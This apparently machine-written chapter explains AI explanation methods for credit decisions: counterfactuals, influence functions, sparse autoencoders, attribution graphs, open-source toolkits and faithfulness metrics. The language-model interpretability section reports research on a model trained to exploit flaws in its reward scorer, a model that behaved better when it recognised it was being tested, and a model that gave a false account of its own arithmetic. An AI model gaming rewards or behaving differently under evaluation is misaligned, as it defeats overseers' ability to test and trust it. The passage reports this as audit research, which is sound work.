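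For a simple model, explanations can be derived by logic instead of search. Létoffé and colleagues define a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to reverse it. In the two-clause rule set, applicant 1272's risk score of 65 is sufficient by itself because it is below both thresholds, so no number of satisfactory accounts would change the prediction.

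A score of 74 would lead to a Bad rating only in combination with the 17 accounts. The sufficient explanation would then contain both features, and changing either one could reverse the decision. A general statement that satisfactory accounts matter to this model would be true but would not help applicant 1272.

The developers themselves reported that experts found about 80% of CEM's explanations for the IT division's misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for a method like LIME. The experts also felt that CEM's explanations showed most of the mistakes to be acceptable. But Arya and colleagues do not report how many experts took part or whether they knew which method had produced each explanation.

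An applicant needs a change they can actually make, not just a mathematically small one. Some features, such as age, can change in only one direction. Others depend on each other. For example, opening a new account also adds a credit inquiry. A developer can restrict the search to achievable changes and include their side effects. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* scores each feature by the probability that changing it would get the applicant the outcome they want. For some applicants, no achievable change works, and the bank should tell them so instead of suggesting an impossible one.

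Advice can also become outdated when a bank retrains its model. A customer may spend a year reducing card use, only to find that the new model sets a stricter threshold. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in credit-scoring models this happened to minority groups at significantly higher rates. A bank could put an expiry date on its advice, or promise to judge the customer by the old model until that date.

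### Surrogates and ProfWeight

A surrogate is trained on the original model's predictions. This takes one prediction per record and one round of training, after which explaining another applicant takes very little computation. The developer then measures how often the two models agree on new records, although agreement does not prove that they use the same features, as Rudin's COMPAS example showed.

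Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018) described how ProfWeight chooses its weights for the training examples in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*. The developer first attaches a small classifier, called a probe, to each of several layers of a trained network. Each probe estimates the probability of the correct label from what its layer has computed. The weight of training case i is the average of these probabilities:

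wᵢ = (1 / number of layers used) × Σ p(correct label for case i at that layer)

If three probes give one case probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the case receives their average, 0.8, as its weight. A harder case with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 receives a weight of 0.3. The developer then retrains the simple model with these weights, so training emphasizes the cases it has a reasonable chance of learning. The method requires training the network and the probes, then training the simple model again. If the hard cases belong mostly to one group of people, that group will have less influence on the simple model.

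The chip manufacturer that used ProfWeight wanted to estimate chip quality during etching because the usual measuring tools cost millions of dollars and could take days. Its tree's performance improved by about 13%, and the top features included certain pressures, certain acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. After an engineer controlled some of these more tightly, wafers within specification increased by 1.3%. Arya and colleagues write that a 1% increase can be worth billions of dollars in this industry.

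The rise in good wafers is more useful evidence than the tree's accuracy, because it suggests that the features the tree identified affected quality. But the developers don't mention a comparison with machines the engineer left alone, so other changes at the factory may have contributed.

### Influence functions

The methods so far explain a prediction through the applicant's features or a simpler model. *Influence functions* trace it to the training data by estimating how the prediction would have changed if one training example had been left out. Arya and colleagues put explanations by influential examples in the same category as explanations by similar ones, but the examples can differ. ProtoDash finds applicants who resemble the current one without using the model, while influence functions find those whose data affected the model's prediction.

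A bank could find out directly by removing one applicant, retraining, and repeating this for every other applicant. For the FICO data this would mean more than 10,000 rounds of training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replaced this with an approximation. Removing training example z changes the error on a test case t by about

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

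Here n is the number of training examples, L is the error, and ∇L describes how the error on an example changes with small changes to each of the model's adjustable numbers. H, the *Hessian*, describes how the average training error curves around the trained model. A positive result means the training example helped with the test case, since removing it would increase the error on that case.

A very simple model shows why the approximation can work. Suppose it predicts the same risk for everyone, equal to the share of Bad outcomes among 100 past applicants. If 52 of them had Bad outcomes, the prediction is 0.52. Removing one of those 52 and retraining lowers the prediction to 51/99, a fall of 0.00485. The same kind of approximation estimates the fall as (1 − 0.52)/100, or 0.00480, without retraining.

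The Hessian is harder to compute for large networks because it has one row and one column for each adjustable number. It has 68,644 entries for the tutorial's network of 262 numbers and a billion billion for a model with a billion, so developers have to approximate it. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

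For neural networks, influence function estimates often match the results of retraining poorly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation: the estimates are much closer to the effect of dropping an example while keeping the model's other predictions near their current values. They are still useful for finding mislabelled records, but a bank should not tell an applicant that the decision would have been different without a particular past customer's record in the training data unless it has retrained the model to check.

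*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applies the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential training passages for small models often just shared words with the output, while those for larger models were more likely to share its subject or reasoning. Influence fell almost to zero when the order of key phrases was reversed, so a passage that named a person before their job did little to help the model name the person when given the job.

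### Inside a language model

Feature attribution can highlight the words in a loan file that affected a language model's answer, but it doesn't show how the model used them. Researchers therefore study the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A single activation is hard to interpret because it may be high for several unrelated subjects.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate these subjects. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list f, in which almost every number is zero, and then rebuilds x from f. In its basic form, training minimises

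‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and none of the fᵢ can be negative. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards using few entries at a time. Researchers call each entry a feature, though it is something the model has learned and not a column in a file. To name one, they read the passages that activate it most strongly, then increase or suppress it and see whether the output changes as expected.

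In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

Later work tested whether such features help with practical problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed.

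In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported using similar features to study whether the model recognised when it was being tested. Suppressing some of the representations linked to fake or suspicious situations made the model misbehave more often, so behavioural tests alone would have made it look somewhat safer than it was.

Sparse autoencoders do less well when researchers already know what they are looking for. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A simple linear classifier trained on the raw activations worked better than one that used the autoencoder's features, and the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. However, the classifier needs labelled examples of the concept, so it cannot replace an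 autoencoder in a search for an unknown fault.

The features also depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting values. In one with about 131,000 features, only 30% reappeared in other runs. A list of features is therefore one useful way to divide up a model's activations, and researchers should not treat it as a complete inventory of its concepts.

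An *attribution graph* connects features to show how a model gets from a prompt to the next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a replacement for parts of the model, built from sparse features that people can interpret.
2. Run one prompt, and hold fixed the model's attention, which is the mechanism that moves information between words.
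3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove weak connections and group related features.
5. Change some features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts what happens.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state, because changing that step changed the answer in the expected way.

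Another graph showed that the model's own explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. When asked, the model said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school, but it had actually used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit.

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model does not reproduce all of the original's activations, so each graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. Because attention is held fixed, the graphs also cannot show why the model attended to one word instead of another, a gap that *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to fill. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a researcher could need hours to understand a graph, so a bank could not study one for every loan file.

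All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rule of Thumb* that many commercial language models are available only through an interface that accepts text and returns an answer. LIME and SHAP still work there in principle, but with default settings LIME needs about 5,000 extra calls to the model for each explanation and SHAP needs about 500, and the customer pays for each call.

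Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative that uses predictions the customer has already collected. It trains one additive model to predict the language model's answers from inputs with random parts hidden, so the additive model learns how much each part helps predict the answer. For a model that predicted the results of court appeals, they compared each method's scores with passages people had marked as important. On a measure where chance is about 0.5, their method reached 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62.

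These figures measure agreement with people, who may have marked passages that the model did not use. The method also shares a weakness with conditional Shapley values. If a neighbourhood's name usually appears alongside a low income in a bank's loan files, the name can score highly because it helps predict the model's answer, even if the model responds only to the income.

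## Choosing and using an open-source toolkit

Researchers and companies publish LIME, Shapley values and rule learning in free software libraries, usually for the programming language Python, so a bank does not have to program these methods itself. The libraries differ in the stages they cover, the models they accept, their licences and when they were last updated. AI Explainability 360 is a good first example because it has methods for all three stages and its developers have described its design in detail.

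### The structure of AI Explainability 360

IBM released the toolkit in August 2019 with eight methods and two metrics for scoring explanations. The addition of LIME and SHAP brought the total to the ten methods that Arya and colleagues described in 2020.

The code groups the methods under six *base classes*, templates that each list the commands every method of one kind must support. The classes follow the steps of building a model.

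| Base class | What it explains | Methods in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| DIExplainer | The data | ProtoDash, DIP-VAE |
| DISExplainer | A model trained to be readable, or to give reasons | Rule sets, weighted rules, TED |
| LocalBBExplainer | One prediction, from inputs and outputs only | LIME, SHAP |
| LocalWBExplainer | One prediction, using the model's internals | CEM and its version for complex images |
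| GlobalBBExplainer | The whole model, from inputs and outputs only | None named |
| GlobalWBExplainer | The whole model, using its internals | ProfWeight |

The class with no named method covers surrogates that need only a model's inputs and outputs, such as a rule set trained on the model's predictions. A bank with no access to the model's internals would want one of these surrogates.

Arya and colleagues modelled the commands on scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, to make them familiar to data scientists. Rule learners use `fit` to train and `explain` to return the result, while CEM uses `explain_instance`, which takes one applicant's record. The rule learner returns clauses as text but CEM returns arrays of numbers, so a developer who switches methods still has to rewrite the code that displays the explanation.

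The classes group methods by what a developer has at each step (unlabelled data, labelled data or a trained model), whereas the same team's decision tree groups them by what a reader wants to know. TED trains on labelled data, so it shares a class with the rule learner, although the tree puts TED on the self-explaining branch.

The class names can mislead too. Arya and colleagues explain in a footnote that "directly interpretable" in the code means only that a method has no surrogate model. The DIExplainer class, short for "Directly Interpretable unsupervised Explainer", includes DIP-VAE, which consists of two neural networks that people cannot interpret directly.

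White-box methods also have to work with whatever software built the model. Neural network frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow each have their own commands for running a network and computing gradients, so the toolkit has adapter classes that translate one common set of commands into those of each framework. A researcher can then write a method such as CEM only once, rather than once for each framework. In 2019 the only adapter was for Keras, which runs on TensorFlow. By 2021 there was also one for PyTorch.

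### A rule set for the credit data

The code below trains a rule set like the one in the credit tutorial. It assumes a table of applications in which the special codes appear as missing values, 1 means Good and 0 means Bad.

```python
from aix360.algorithms.rbm import FeatureBinarizer, BooleanRuleCG, BRCGExplainer

binarizer = FeatureBinarizer(negations=True)
train_conditions = binarizer.fit_transform(train_applications)

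learner = BooleanRuleCG(lambda0=0.001, lambda1=0.001, CNF=True)
explainer = BRCGExplainer(learner)
explainer.fit(train_conditions, train_outcomes)
print(explainer.explain()["rules"])

test_predictions = explainer.predict(binarizer.transform(test_applications))
```

`FeatureBinarizer` turns the features into yes-or-no conditions. The two `lambda` settings are the penalties for each clause and each condition. `CNF=True` makes the algorithm write rules for Bad instead of Good. `fit` runs the search and `explain` returns the clauses. The last line applies the rules to the held-back applicants, using `transform` instead of `fit_transform` so that they get the same thresholds as the training applicants.

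To find the changes that would reverse applicant 1272's rejection, the developer would give the neural network to `CEMExplainer` and call `explain_instance` on that applicant's record. The toolkit's Python Package Index page, *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, specifies Python 3.10 for rule learning and ProtoDash but Python 3.6 for CEM, SHAP and ProfWeight, so repeating the whole credit tutorial requires two Python environments. The developer also has to name the methods when installing the toolkit, because the basic command doesn't install the extra packages that individual methods need.

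### What the developers learned

The developers learned two of their lessons from the financial institution whose validation team asked IBM for training. The institution had neural networks built in more than one framework, which showed how useful the adapters were. It also used computers with no internet connection for security reasons. The usual installation command downloads packages and would not work on them, so the developers planned installation packages for each operating system.

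A third lesson concerned licences. The developers replaced CPLEX, the commercial solver in the rule-learning algorithm, because its cost would have put off many users. Arya and colleagues compared the two versions on 15 datasets. The new version balanced accuracy and simplicity less well than the original on average, but better than earlier rule-learning methods. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a free toolkit.

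By 9 September 2021, the toolkit had 26,218 downloads from PyPI, 923 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub, and about 35 distinct visitors a day to its GitHub page. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. A large group from a major financial regulator also consulted the developers about how to update the regulator's rules on explainability, which may have mattered more than the downloads.

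In 2021, researchers were adding four methods from their own papers to the toolkit, for a release due that December. The methods were based on counterfactual explanations and influence functions, and none of them is in the list for version 0.3.0. That version did add methods for time series, as well as Interpretable Model Differencing, which a bank could use when it replaces a credit model. Trusted-AI's *Releases* describes this method as learning rules for the cases in which two models disagree. It needs only the training data and the models' predictions.

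Work on the toolkit has since slowed. In October 2024, Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data about open-source projects, counted 1,623 stars, but the latest code upload was from July. Contributors were still proposing changes in January 2025, but PyPI still offered version 0.3.0 in May 2026.

### Comparing the toolkits

In their 2019 paper, Arya and colleagues compared their toolkit with eight others in a table with six columns: data explanations, directly interpretable models, local post-hoc methods, global post-hoc methods, persona-specific explanations and metrics. Their own toolkit had a tick in every column, and none of the others had one for data explanations, persona-specific explanations or metrics.

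One of the competitors made this table, and its choice of columns favoured that competitor's toolkit. The persona column covered only one method, IBM's TED. A tick meant only that a toolkit had at least one method in a category, so one method counted as much as ten. The table also left out the SHAP library and Meta's Captum library, which was first released in the same month as the paper.

The table below gives more of the information needed to choose a toolkit. Its dates come mainly from SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), Seldon's *Releases* (2024), and piwheels' *captum* and *interpret-core*.

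| Toolkit | Stages | Data | Model access | Metrics for explanations | Licence | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360 | All three | Tables, text, images, time series | Both kinds | Two | Apache 2.0 | Version 0.3.0 on PyPI in May 2026 |
| InterpretML | In-model, post-model | Mainly tables | Mostly black-box | None in IBM's 2019 table | MIT | 0.7.8, March 2026 |
| Captum | Post-model | Anything a PyTorch model accepts | Mostly white-box | Two | BSD | 0.9.0, April 2026 |
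| Alibi | Post-model | Tables, text, images | Both kinds | None in IBM's 2019 table | Business Source License | 0.9.6, April 2024 |
| SHAP | Post-model | Tables, text, images | Both kinds | Some benchmark code | MIT | 0.52.0, May 2026 |
| Quantus | Scores post-model explanations | Tables, images, time series | Neural networks in PyTorch or TensorFlow | More than 35 | GNU Lesser GPL | Code changes in July 2025 |

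InterpretML is the most obvious choice for a bank that can still choose its model, because it includes the explainable boosting machine. Since March 2024, it has been able to force a curve to only rise or only fall during training, but InterpretML's *Releases* (2024) recommends adjusting the curves after training instead.

Captum suits a bank that already has a neural network in PyTorch. Version 0.8.0 added two ways to calculate influence functions, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. One is slow but exact, so a developer can use it on a small network to check faster approximations. According to Anaconda, Captum's developers still call it a beta version, even though it was first released in 2019.

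SHAP is narrower, since nearly everything in it concerns Shapley values, but it supports many kinds of model. DALEX, a library for both R and Python, could suit a credit team that works in R. According to IBM's 2019 comparison, it included LIME, SHAP and several ways to plot a model's behaviour against its inputs. A comparison that old is a poor guide to how well the software works with current versions of R and Python, so a team considering DALEX should check its latest release first.

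Quantus uses other libraries to generate explanations and then scores them, for example by removing features and measuring how much the prediction changes. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Confusion to Clarity* that most of its metrics work only on feature attributions. They found just three metrics for explanations by example, all for images. Their own tool, ProtoScore, evaluates neural networks that learn prototypes during training. ProtoDash picks past applicants without such a network, so neither Quantus nor ProtoScore helps the bank much in scoring the examples it shows to loan officers.

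The MIT, BSD and Apache licences let a bank use software commercially without paying. Alibi also had an Apache licence until 22 January 2024, when its owner, Seldon, changed the terms for version 0.9.5 onwards. Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* explains that development and testing remain free, but a company needs a paid subscription to use Alibi on models in production, for example to explain a bank's real refusals.

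Each new version of Alibi switches to the Apache licence four years after its release, so version 0.9.6 will become free for commercial use in April 2028. Versions before 0.9.5 came out under Apache terms, which do not expire. Seldon's page includes a question about this, but the answer is placeholder text that begins "Lorem ipsum".

### Software for time series

A bank may also have data in which order matters, such as a customer's card balance each month. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, searched GitHub for software that explains models of such data. Their five searches on 5 December 2025 returned 750 results. Removing duplicates left 589, and dropping projects that very few people had bookmarked or copied left 115. They checked these by hand and kept six that claimed to support time series, came as Python packages,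 had adequate documentation and contained at least two explanation methods or two metrics.

| Framework | Explanation methods | Designed for time series | Metrics | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSInterpret | 16 | 6 | 0 | November 2025 |
| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 | November 2024 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 1 | 0 | December 2025 |
| Quantus | 26 | 0 | 36 | July 2025 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 9 | 17 | September 2025 |
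| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 6 | 11 | October 2023 |

Many of these methods appear in several frameworks. Counting each method once leaves 51, of which 16 were designed for time series. The rest may still run on time series, but nobody has necessarily checked that they account for the order of the data or the links between series recorded together.

The frameworks have 52 different metrics. Peter and colleagues classed 44 as compatible with time series and six as restricted to images, and only two were designed for time series. They based compatibility on what the developers state, so a compatible metric may not give sensible results. Many metrics change one feature at a time, which makes little sense if each month's balance depends on the previous one.

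Peter and colleagues could compare only one metric across frameworks, ROC-AUC, which measures how well an explanation's scores separate the parts of the input that are supposed to matter from the rest. Quantus and time_interpret gave consistent ROC-AUC values. XTSC-Bench takes all its metrics from Quantus, so agreement between XTSC-Bench and Quantus would not have been informative.

Only one of the 51 methods can explain a prediction in terms of frequencies as well as moments in time. Peter and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female speakers by how they said "nine". When the explanation was plotted over time, the highest importance scores were scattered over the peaks of the sound wave. When it was plotted by frequency, they fell within the usual pitch ranges, 165 to 255 hertz for the woman and 90 to 155 for the man. These were only two recordings, but they show how an explanation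 can be hard to read because it uses the wrong units. A lender might have the same problem with a model that responds to seasonal patterns in spending.

The review does not include AI Explainability 360, although version 0.3.0 has three methods for time series. The searches may have missed it because the project's short description and keywords on GitHub do not mention time series. Other general toolkits could be missing for the same reason.

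### Libraries for the inside of a language model

Captum can attribute a language model's answer to parts of the prompt. Researchers who study the model's internal activations generally use other libraries.

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda started in 2022, is one of the best-known toolkits for studying the internals of language models. It loads an openly available model into its own code and gives every internal step a named access point. A researcher can save all the activations for a prompt with one command, or replace some of them and see how the answer changes. By default, TransformerLens also rewrites some of the model's weights in a form that is easier to analyse, which changes some activations but not the model's predictions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original activations may then give misleading results, so researchers using one have to turn the rewriting off.

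The nnsight library, from a group at Northeastern University, works on the original PyTorch model instead of a rewritten copy. It can therefore be used on more kinds of model, but the internal parts keep the names the model's developers gave them, so code for one model may not run on another. A newer library, nnterp, builds on nnsight and standardizes these names. Researchers can also use nnsight to run experiments on large models hosted elsewhere, though a bank would have to check its privacy obligations before sending loan files to an outside service.

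More specialised libraries build on this kind of access. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders, and circuit-tracer, released in 2025, produces attribution graphs for some open models. Both need access to the model's weights, as do the methods they implement.

### A selection procedure

A bank can narrow the choice in the following order:

1. Write down who will read the explanation and what they want to know. A refused applicant who asks what to change needs a library with counterfactual or contrastive explanations, and feature scores will not do.
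2. Establish what access the bank has to the model, and which framework it uses.
3. Read the licence for the exact version, including any limits on use in production.
4. Check the latest release, the supported Python versions and the unanswered bug reports in the project's own repository.
5. Install the library on the type of computer that will run it, without an internet connection if that is how the bank works.
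6. Try it on a model simple enough to explain by hand.
7. Set every important option explicitly, and save the settings and version numbers with each explanation.

The sixth step takes only a few minutes and can catch serious mistakes before applicants receive the results. Suppose a test model adds two points of risk for every recent credit inquiry, and an applicant has five inquiries while the average applicant has three. The interventional Shapley value for inquiries should be 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. If the library returns another number, the developer has misunderstood a setting or found a bug.

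In the credit case, following the procedure would lead the bank to several libraries. InterpretML can train an additive model to compare with the bank's network. If the network is in PyTorch, Captum can produce feature scores and Quantus can test them. AI Explainability 360 is still useful for producing rule sets and finding similar past applicants, features the other libraries mostly lack. To generate applicant 1272's three changes, the bank would have to keep an old Python environment running or find maintained counterfactual software. Maintained software is safer for a service that applicants will depend on for years.

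None of this shows whether the model discriminates, which requires separate tests.

### Common faults

A library uses a default value for every option the developer leaves out. Captum's default baseline for integrated gradients is zero, which is a poor choice for unscaled credit data. Captum's introductory example sets a better pattern by stating the baseline, fixing the random seed so that another run gives the same result, and computing how far the scores are from adding up to the change in the model's output.

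SHAP sometimes uses only a sample of the past applicants it receives for comparison. If the sample in the inquiries example averaged 3.2 inquiries instead of 3, the score would be 3.6 instead of 4. Version 0.52.0 added a message reporting the sampling, but Python normally hides messages of that type, so many developers will never see it.

Defaults also change between versions. In March 2024, InterpretML raised the maximum number of training rounds for its models from 5,000 to 25,000. Two teams using different versions could therefore both report "default settings" and have different models.

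**Changed results.** Also in March 2024, SHAP changed how it returns scores for a model with several outputs, such as one for Bad and one for Good. Before the change, item 1 of the result (the second item, since Python counts from zero) held every applicant's scores for the second output. Now it can hold the second applicant's scores for both outputs. Old code that asks for item 1 may still run without an error but display the wrong numbers.

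An upgrade can also correct mistakes. In March 2025, SHAP's developers fixed an error that produced wrong scores for tree models built with recent versions of scikit-learn when the data had missing values, as the FICO file does. A bank that never upgrades keeps such errors, while one that upgrades automatically may start giving applicants different reasons without noticing. A bank can avoid both problems by keeping a fixed set of test applicants and comparing their explanations before and after each upgrade.

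**Stale dependencies.** The packages a library relies on continue to change after its own developers stop updating it. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* lists a proposal from around the start of 2025 to make one of AI Explainability 360's methods work again by requiring a specific version of NumPy, a package for numerical work. The toolkit's SHAP component needs Python 3.6, while SHAP itself has required Python 3.11 or later since November 2025. A bank that uses SHAP through the toolkit therefore cannot get the corrected version of SHAP. Python 3.6 stopped receiving security fixes in December 2021, and many banks' security departments would refuse it for that reason alone.

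Version numbers do not always identify the code either. GitHub's copy of AI Explainability 360 includes a method for certifying explanations that is missing from the list on PyPI, although both are numbered 0.3.0. The PyPI page also still lists version 0.3.0 as coming soon, although it can already be downloaded there. A developer who installs from GitHub should record the exact revision of the code.

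**Different results from the same method.** Peter and colleagues trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block, a heart condition, from electrocardiograms. They then explained its predictions with integrated gradients from two libraries: TSInterpret, which uses Captum's code, and SIGN-XAI-2, which uses code from the Zennit library. The results differed, although both used 50 steps and a baseline of zero.

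Over 443 test recordings, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. No recording's correlation exceeded 0.5. The four other methods tested, including occlusion and simple gradients, gave identical results in different libraries once the settings matched. The problem may therefore be specific to these two versions of integrated gradients, but a developer who had tried only one library would have had no reason to suspect it.

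In the example that Peter and colleagues show, only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists look for. This does not prove that the Zennit version is correct, because the network could have relied on something else. A better check is to add up each library's scores and compare the total with the change in the network's output, since the two should match for integrated gradients. If they do not, the library has not calculated integrated gradients for that output.

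## Scoring explanations by removing features

Adding up the scores is a useful check on integrated gradients, but wrong scores can still have the right total, and many methods produce scores that need not add up to any particular total. A more general group of tests is based on the assumption that removing a feature that matters to a prediction should change the model's output. These tests are a form of functionally-grounded evaluation.

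Most models can't accept a record with a missing feature, so the tester replaces the feature with a baseline value, such as zero or the average. The choice of baseline can decide the result. For example, the two-clause rule set rates applicant 1272 Bad with a risk score of 65. Replacing the score with 72 leaves the rating at Bad, so the feature seems not to matter, but replacing it with 80 changes the rating to Good.

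### Faithfulness correlation and monotonicity

The first of AI Explainability 360's two metrics, *faithfulness correlation*, measures whether the features with the highest scores are also the ones whose removal most reduces the model's confidence:

1. Replace the most important feature with its baseline value, run the model, and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
2. Restore that feature, then do the same with each of the others.
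3. Calculate the correlation between the importances and the recorded probabilities, and reverse its sign so that 1 is the best score.

Suppose an explanation gives three features importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one alone results in a probability of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75, respectively.

| Feature | Importance | Difference from mean (0.3) | Probability after removal | Difference from mean (0.567) | Product of differences |
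|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.167 | −0.033 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.017 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.183 | −0.037 |

The products add up to −0.070. The squared differences add up to 0.080 for the importances and 0.0617 for the probabilities, and the square root of 0.080 × 0.0617 is 0.0702. The correlation is −0.070 / 0.0702, or about −0.997. Reversing the sign gives a score of about 0.997, which is almost perfect.

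If the tester picks another baseline value for feature A, removing A might leave the probability at 0.70 instead of 0.40. The products would then add up to only −0.010, the square root would become 0.0416, and the score would fall to about 0.24, even though the model and the explanation are the same as before.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined a more general version that removes several features at once. The tester draws random sets S of a fixed size and calculates the correlation, across those sets, between two quantities:

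Σ φᵢ for the features in S, and f(x) − f(x with S at its baseline values)

Here φᵢ is the importance of feature i and f is the model's output. When each set contains one feature, this gives the same result as the toolkit's version.

Removing features one at a time can miss important ones. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

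In another of their examples, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, because the method splits the joint effect equally between the first two features. But removing either of those two lowers the output by 4. Bhatt and colleagues' formula therefore scores these correct Shapley values at −0.75 when features are removed one at a time, 0.45 when they are removed in pairs and 0.95 when they are removed in threes. A faithfulness correlation means little unless the tester states the set size.

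The toolkit's second metric, *monotonicity*, starts with every feature at its baseline value. The tester restores the features that counted in favour of the predicted class, from least to most important, and checks that the probability of that class rises at each step. This test is weak because, if a model simply adds up contributions, restoring any of these features raises the probability, so an explanation that ranked them in reverse would also pass.

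### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion tests change features cumulatively. For a *deletion curve*, the tester replaces the most important feature, then the second most important as well, and so on, recording the output after each step. The score is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average output. A lower score is better, because a good ranking makes the output fall early. For an *insertion curve*, the tester starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores the most important ones first, so a higher score is better.

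Suppose the model in the three-feature example gave a probability of 0.90. Removing A lowers it to 0.40, removing A and B lowers it to 0.20, and removing all three lowers it to 0.10. The deletion score is the average of these, 0.23. If an explanation had ranked the features in reverse, the probabilities after each deletion might be 0.75, 0.50 and 0.10, for a worse score of 0.45. With the correct ranking, insertion gives 0.50 with A alone, 0.75 with A and B, and 0.90 with all three, for an average of 0.72.

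In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) follow the usual practice for images by setting deleted pixels to zero but starting insertion from a blurred copy. They subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number. They also trained a neural network to produce rankings that do well on these curves. Across four image models, it had the highest average score of the nine methods they compared, although it came fifth on one model. Because the network was trained to do well on this test, it needs other evidence in its favour, and Møller and colleagues ran several other tests.

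Whether a high or low score is good depends on which output the tester measures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at each step and records how often the language model's answer flips to another class. By this measure, a good explanation has a high deletion score and a low insertion score, the opposite of the usual rule.

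Software written for images may need adapting for tables. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) had to reshape each record as if it were an image before the Quantus library would run its version of the deletion test. Their paper, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, uses 32 datasets to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend more on the dataset than on how well the model predicted, so an accurate model may not have faithful explanations.

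With their data preparation, removing a feature can also create an impossible record. Like many developers, they split each categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns. If a tester removes the "homeowner" column by setting it to 0, and the other housing columns are already 0, the record describes someone with no housing status.

### Infidelity

Correlation ignores the size of the importances, so doubling them all leaves the score unchanged. *Infidelity* tests whether they predict the actual change in the output. The tester makes many random changes to the record and averages

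( Σ φᵢ × Iᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

where I is the amount subtracted from each feature. The first part is the change that the explanation predicts, the second is the change that occurs, and lower is better.

In the three-feature example, suppose that removing a feature changes its value by one unit. With the original baseline values, the probability falls by 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 from its starting value of 0.90. The importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 differ from these drops by 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so infidelity is (0 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) / 3, or about 0.002. Doubling the importances would raise infidelity to 0.105 but leave the faithfulness correlation at 0.997. Infidelity is therefore suitable only for methods whose scores are in the units of the model's output, not for those that only rank features.

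An explanation can score perfectly on infidelity and badly on other removal tests. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and compared three explanations of one prediction. The explanation with zero infidelity came last when they removed each explanation's top two features, and also when they kept only those two. Their infidelity test changed one feature at a time, so it did not measure how the features worked in pairs.

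### Removing features and retraining

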